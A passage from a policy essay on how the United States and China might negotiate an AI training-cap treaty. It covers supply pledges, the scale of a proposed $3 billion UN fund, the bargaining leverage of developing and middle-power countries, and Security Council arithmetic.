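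Governments could copy this for AI by having a neutral institution hold the weights of capable models and run them for any compliant member that lost its supplier. This would be less useful than storing uranium because models become outdated much faster. A model stored in January might be well behind the market by December, so the companies would have to keep supplying new ones, and they could quietly stop.

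A pledge not to cut off compliant members is the concession India has come closest to requesting. Washington would have to give up the power to reimpose its June ban, and Beijing would have to give up the limits on foreign access that it was reportedly weighing. Both governments would insist on an exception for national security, and an exception that each could interpret for itself would nullify the pledge.

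The United States has already broken a promise of this kind to India. In 1963 it agreed to supply enriched uranium for the Tarapur power station, near Mumbai, for thirty years, and India put the station under inspection. American deliveries stopped after the 1978 US law on inspections, and France took over the supply in 1982. The United States could answer that India had itself broken faith by testing a nuclear device. But the Tarapur reactors had not contributed to the device, and the United States changed the terms of a signed agreement by passing a domestic law.

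A stronger pledge would limit the exception rather than claim to abolish it. For example, an exporter could suspend a service for thirty days, but would then have to restore it unless the treaty's board agreed that the danger was real. The June ban lasted 18 days, so this rule would not have prevented it, but it would have given Indian customers a date by which the ban had to end and a body to appeal to.

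### How large a fund would have to be

Guterres proposed a $3 billion UN fund, an amount UN News quotes him as calling "less than one per cent" of one technology company's annual revenue. That is true of a company with sales above $300 billion, but investment is a more useful comparison. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, expects Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta to invest more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier.

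*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four companies' own capital spending forecasts for the year and gets $720–740 billion. Guterres's fund would be about 0.4% of that. The forecasts rose by roughly $80 billion between January and October, more than 25 times the fund, and no one treated the increase as a crisis.

A single charity has promised the equivalent of a third of the UN target. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion to widen access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). The money is separate from the UN's fund, and the foundation decides how to spend it.

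How much $3 billion could achieve depends heavily on the cap. At the 2025 price that MIRI used, about $31,000 for an Nvidia H100 chip, it would buy some 96,000 chips, or about 740 for each of the 130-odd members of the G77. With that many chips, each country could train a model up to MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations in about sixteen days, but training one up to a cap of 10^27 would take more than forty years.

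The calculation leaves out buildings, electricity and engineers, which would take much of the money, but the conclusion is sound. A strict cap takes more away from latecomers but makes equality up to the cap much cheaper to provide. Washington and Beijing could afford to give every member the means to reach a low cap, but with a high one they would probably have to pay for a shared facility. All 96,000 chips together could finish a run of 10^27 operations in about four months.

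Donors could break the promise by not paying. Rich countries have long accepted a UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, but Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded it in 2023. The ozone fund did better, partly because its treaty tied recipients' duties to the money. An AI treaty could do the same, and it could also raise the money directly from the companies. A 0.5% levy on the four companies' investment would have raised $3.6 billion in 2026.

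Washington might resist equal votes because they would stop donors from steering the money to their own cloud companies. The difficulty for China would be paying in as a donor, when it has received large grants from the ozone fund as a developing country. A binding contribution would also end its freedom to decide how much help it can afford.

### What developing countries can bargain with

Washington and Beijing would grant these concessions only if they needed something in return. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that low-income countries have very little leverage, and that even middle powers, such as India and most of Europe, do not control the computing power, model weights or online services they depend on. These countries can still offer data, natural resources or a useful place in the supply chain.

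The claim about middle powers is a little too strong. One Taiwanese company makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and, as O'Keefe points out, a single Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them. Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts. A coalition that included these countries could do real harm to either superpower. But they are all rich, and most are American allies, so developing countries would need to persuade them to use their leverage on others' behalf.

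Sites for data centres give some developing countries more bargaining power. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, warned that non-democratic countries with capital, spare energy and flexible rules were trying to build frontier-scale data centres and might surpass the United States. This description fits the Gulf states far better than Kenya or Bolivia. The sites are also worth little without imported chips, and a training cap would reduce demand for new sites, although companies would still need somewhere to run their models.

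The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt and can move its price. After the country halted exports in February 2025, the price more than doubled by the end of the year. But most cobalt goes into batteries and alloys, and Chinese companies own many of the Congolese mines. A government that restricted cobalt exports to influence an AI treaty would mainly hurt carmakers, not the chip designers it wanted to pressure.

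Developing countries have many AI users but account for little spending. Dennis and colleagues estimated that a month of moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 in early 2025. That was about 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. American and Chinese firms want these users for the future and have been competing for them with low prices and free models.

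Much of this leverage depends on the rivalry between the United States and China. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that this competition strongly affects how AI's benefits spread. Tran's swing states gain influence by delaying, by siding with each power on different issues and by mediating between them. AI Frontiers assumes in all three futures it considers that the two powers remain competitors. A joint treaty would weaken that influence, so developing countries may be best able to extract promises before Washington and Beijing agree on a text.

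A group of middle powers could also organise first, by accepting limits on dangerous AI among themselves and inviting others to join. They could promise to restrict trade with anyone who broke those limits, including the superpowers. With enough members, the group would have its own text to counter a US–China draft. It would need to act early, because a government that thought it was close to a decisive lead in AI might accept almost any trade loss to reach it.

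### Whether the two powers need their consent

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a US–China treaty would create no obligations for other countries without their consent. But the United States and China could limit themselves without anyone else's consent, and they have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest known AI clusters.

The United States and China could also restrain other countries without getting them to sign an agreement, by refusing to sell them chips. This would require the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and of places such as Malaysia through which smugglers move chips. Most of Africa and Latin America would not be involved, so the two countries might offer those regions little.

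The United States and China could also go through the UN Security Council. In 2004 the Council adopted resolution 1540, which ordered every country to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. India, which was not on the Council, objected to the Council prescribing laws for India's parliament. A similar order on AI would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from Russia, Britain or France.

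Africa and Asia hold five of the ten elected seats on the Security Council, and Latin America and the Caribbean hold two. If all seven refused to back a resolution, it could get no more than eight of the nine votes it needs, even with every permanent member in favour. The seven rarely vote as one, and Japan or South Korea often fills one of the Asian seats, but a united Global South could block the two powers in the Council.

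Washington and Beijing would also need more countries' consent as training became more efficient. If efficiency kept tripling each year, an estimate MIRI's drafters cite, a run that needs 100,000 H100s for four months today would need about 1,200 in four years and cost less than $40 million in 2025 prices. Far more countries could then ignore a treaty they disliked. Washington and Beijing would have to choose between paying for those countries' agreement and policing ever smaller numbers of chips. Paying would probably cost less if they began before the holdouts could build anything.
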